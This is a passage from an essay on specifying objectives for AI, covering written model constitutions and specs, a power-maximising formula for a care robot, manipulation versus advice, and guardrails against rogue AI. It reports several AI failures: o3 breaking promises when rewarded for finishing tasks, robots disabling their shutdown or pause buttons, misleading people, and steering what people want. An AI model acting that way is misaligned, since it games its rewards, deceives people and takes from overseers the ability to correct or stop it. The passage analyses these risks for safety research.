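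This makes the fixed rule longer but doesn't rule it out. People solve the same problem every day when they decide whether a friend is being forgetful or stubborn. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. A robot could learn the shared assumptions from the way people talk about each other. The learned part would then include a theory of when a person's behaviour reflects his wishes, and an error in that theory would affect everything the robot infers. Asking him what he wants doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that he means it and knows what he wants.

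### A written text and its reader

LeCun compared designing objectives to making laws. Laws use words such as "reasonable care", which language models can apply but a formula can't. Developers of language models now write long texts about values for them.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the text as a crucial part of training. The text itself, *Claude's Constitution*, is written mainly for Claude. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

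OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. The new version has five basic values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also drops much of the detailed guidance on style and adds a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. That section gives the model much the same task as an assistance game, but describes it in prose instead of a formula.

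Both texts are fixed in the sense that the model's own learning can't alter them. But training turns each text into dispositions, and the model acts from those rather than consulting the text as an objective, the way a planner would consult LeCun's cost module. If later training changes the dispositions, the model's behaviour drifts while the text stays the same.

A designer could bring the text closer to LeCun's scheme by freezing a language model and using it to score plans:

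cost = M(text, predicted outcome).

Here people write the text, and M, the learned network that reads it, no longer changes. This lets the text express rich concepts in very few words, such as "Respect his refusals." A good reader would interpret "no, with juice" as a request for juice. The designers no longer have to define refusal, because M learned the concept from human writing.

People can check the text by reading it, but they can't check M that way. Two frozen models might interpret "dignity" differently, just as reward models built on Gemma and Llama ranked love and freedom differently after training on the same human comparisons. Adding more text is only a limited help. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the preamble should help where it is unclear how to apply the rest of the document, but the model has to interpret the preamble too. McDowell's pupil,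 who wrote 1004 after 1000, would have had the same trouble with a written rule for following the original rule.

Examples can settle some of what general statements leave open, if they cover difficult cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the spec's new examples several considerations point to the same answer, so a model doesn't learn what to do when they conflict. For the care robot, a text might explain that it must not hold the man's jaw open. That is violent, dangerous and against his will, so the robot would learn very little from it about the porridge, which is only against his will.

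Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line for his review and concluded that they are similar in philosophy and practice. Nobody could compare two versions of a neural network that way. A text also gives outsiders a standard for judging a model's behaviour. Anthropic promises to report where Claude departs from the company's intentions, which makes sense only because the company wrote those intentions down. Because both companies can revise their texts, the Specification Trap's case against closed lists of values applies less to these texts, although the objective is then fixed only until the next revision.

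### Understanding and caring

Yudkowsky compared writing down human values to writing a rule by hand that recognises cats. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote that language models had weakened this kind of argument, because GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people, and anyone could ask it to. He concluded that telling a machine which outcomes are good was much easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested.

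They replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, but worried that it wouldn't act on them, as in the older slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett answered that he didn't dispute this. He was arguing that people now had a usable function for telling good outcomes from bad ones, and that earlier writing had treated getting one as a hard part of the problem.

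The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that a model can know what honesty means without being moved by it, but he thinks the knowledge still helps. Natural selection couldn't make people want to maximise their genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty from human text, before most of the training that shapes their motives, so their motives are more likely to involve those concepts. He also thinks that people who count every strange failure of a model as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

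The experiment with o3 shows that a model can understand a value without acting on it. Late versions of the model presumably understood promises at least as well as early ones, yet broke them far more often when the grader rewarded finishing the task.

Barnett's point matters more for a design like LeCun's than for a language model that acts on its own motives. LeCun's planner minimises whatever the cost module computes. If the module contains M, the planner doesn't have to care about dignity, because M's understanding enters the score directly. This answers the objection about caring, but it requires M's understanding to be much more reliable. GPT-4 judged situations that people described to it, whereas M would have the same problem as the kindness score, because the planner would seek out any odd plan that M misjudged. Judging ordinary cases as well as most people do is weak evidence that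 M would judge such plans correctly.

### Counting what he can do

A robot could also try to leave people able to get what they want, whatever that is. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, write this as a formula. Their robot doesn't know people's actual goals and doesn't try to guess them. It considers a wide range of possible goals, each of them an event that someone might want to bring about, and estimates how likely the person would be to succeed if he tried. His power in situation s is

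W(s) = log₂ X(s), where X(s) = V(s, g₁)² + V(s, g₂)² + …

and V(s, g) is his chance of achieving goal g. The formula allows other exponents, but Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment.

If the old man can have tea or coffee for certain, X = 1² + 1² = 2, so he has one bit of power. Now suppose he can choose between two vending machines, and each gives one of two drinks at random: tea or milk from the first, coffee or juice from the second. Whichever of the four drinks he wants, he has at best an even chance of getting it, so X = 4 × (½)² = 1 and his power is zero. Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones.

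For several people, the robot's reward at each moment is

−(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^η,

with η slightly above 1, which makes it prefer power to be spread evenly over time. The fractions protect people who have little power. If the man and his sister each have two sure options, the sum in brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away his last choice and giving her a thousand options makes it 1 + 0.001, which is worse. No number of options for her could make up for his loss.

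The formula produces some sensible behaviour that nobody wrote into it. People make more mistakes when they have too many options, so the robot limits how many it offers. For example, if a person is about seven times as likely to pick the dish he wants as any other given dish, the best menu has about six dishes. The robot also asks for confirmation, because a command may be a mistake. In one simple model, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks twice before it obeys.

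Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and the place she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way.

This objective handles the porridge case better than the cost function in the first chapter. If the robot offers the tablet openly, the man can take it or go without. If the robot hides the tablet, he loses the second option. This reduces his power, so the objective penalises the deception even though it has no term for consent.

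However, the objective also counts the man's later power. Suppose he has ten sure options a day, and hiding the tablet once leaves him five that day. With η set to 1 for simplicity, this lowers the objective by 1/5 − 1/10 = 0.1. If a stroke would leave him only two options a day from tomorrow on, it would lower the objective by 0.4 a day, or about 40 in total with a daily discount factor of 0.99. The robot will then hide the tablet whenever skipping it raises the risk of a stroke by more than about 0.25 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is nearly 3 percentage points. By choosing the discount factor, the designers decide how much the robot respects his refusal, though they hoped to leave that kind of question to him.

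Heitzig and Potham report similar problems with their own approach. The robot may disable a button that would destroy it, since it couldn't help anyone afterwards. If it considers itself useful enough, it may also disable its pause button. It may mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs would help them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. In case the formula misses something important about power, they also have the robot choose actions at random, with high-scoring actions more likely, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

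Each V comes from a world model and a model of human behaviour, which covers people's habits, their mistakes and the social norms they expect others to follow. A real robot would learn most of this. It would have to learn what the man can do but not what he values, and abilities are easier to test than values. But Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models. A robot that overestimates how well the man copes with the stairs will count options he doesn't have.

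### Advice and manipulation

Suppose the robot wants the man to move to a care home, and over several months it talks him into wanting to go. He could still stay at home, so each V is unchanged and so is his power. Heitzig and Potham's formula penalises lies that stop him from reaching a goal, but not changes to the goals themselves. Their robot treats all his possible goals alike, so it has no particular reason to change his mind. A robot that combined the formula with any other aim might have a reason.

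Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that this gap is very hard to close. His criticism covers empowerment, obedience and openness to correction in general, though he doesn't discuss Heitzig and Potham's formula. People's wants can change, and he knows of no principled way to distinguish advice, which changes them well, from manipulation, which changes them badly.

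In his view, the distinction seems simple because people picture free will as a cause that has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated him. If Ahmed presses it for his own reasons, we trace the act to Ahmed and stop there. But Ahmed's reasons also have causes, in his biology, his upbringing and what people have told him. The better an AI can predict how its words will change what Ahmed wants, the less sense it makes to say a choice came from him alone.

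Byrnes considers several repairs. Designers could penalise any difference between what a person wants and what he would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but then telling him a true fact could count as manipulation. They could require the AI to be indifferent to what he ends up believing, but Byrnes thinks nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. They could also train the AI to judge, as people do, which conversations are acceptable. This replaces a definition with human judgement, which the AI could gradually shift.

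One reader replied that a simple concept of non-manipulation probably does exist. The reader argued that a capable mind splits problems into smaller ones, and the parts working on them must somehow avoid overwriting one another's goals, so any such mind would have a working notion of non-manipulation. Byrnes answered that human minds don't consist of separate agents in this way. For example, while someone dries a sweater for a party, their wish to look nice stays in the background and rules out shrinking it.

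Byrnes also admits that people manage to help each other while believing in this kind of free will. A flawed picture can be good enough, as when someone who calculates spacecraft orbits at work still sees the moon follow her home. He isn't reassured, because people who become skilled at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership and keep doing it. An AI might similarly manipulate people while classifying all of it as helpful advice.

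His criticism is most serious for an AI that can predict and steer a person's wants over years. For the care robot, cruder rules may be enough. Designers could forbid it to mention the care home unless the man it looks after brings it up first, or they could let his daughter read what it says to him. These rules don't define manipulation, and a very persuasive robot could get round them, but people use similarly imperfect rules to protect one another from salesmen.

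### Safe without sharing our values

All these proposals try to connect the objective to what people want. Carlsmith questions how close the connection has to be. His essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs strange, inhuman drives, and that powerful AIs with such drives will cause a catastrophe.

Carlsmith agrees that the drives may be strange, and he accepts Yudkowsky's point about fragility for an AI that pursues its long-term goals to the extreme. But he thinks developers should avoid building such AIs and aim for ones that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue in ways such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Whether an AI behaves this way depends mostly on how it regards the actions open to it now, and much less on what it wants the distant future to look like.

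In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the rogue act, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. A strong enough aversion can prevent the act even if it doesn't resemble human conscience. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, many of which are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. Likewise, the aversion has to work only in the dangerous situations the AI actually encounters.

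This supports hand-written guardrails, which are aversions to stated kinds of action. On Carlsmith's view, an objective could be safe without rich values, as long as people supply those values through their instructions. The objective would need a learned part to recognise rogue actions, but that is a narrower task than recognising everything people care about.

Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term goals may look for the nearest plan that its aversions don't cover. For example, a robot that won't hide a tablet in food might dissolve it in tea. Strange motives also make it harder for people to predict how an aversion will apply in a new case. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such aversions in machines smarter than people, and hopes to use them only for the earlier systems that help researchers find something better.

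His argument is about preventing AIs from taking control, and the porridge plan poses no such risk. A robot that follows instructions safely will crush the tablet if the man's daughter tells it to. Nayebi's ranked safety objectives left the same gap. Designers who leave the values to people still have to decide whose instructions the robot should follow, and what it should do when the person it cares for can't say what he wants.
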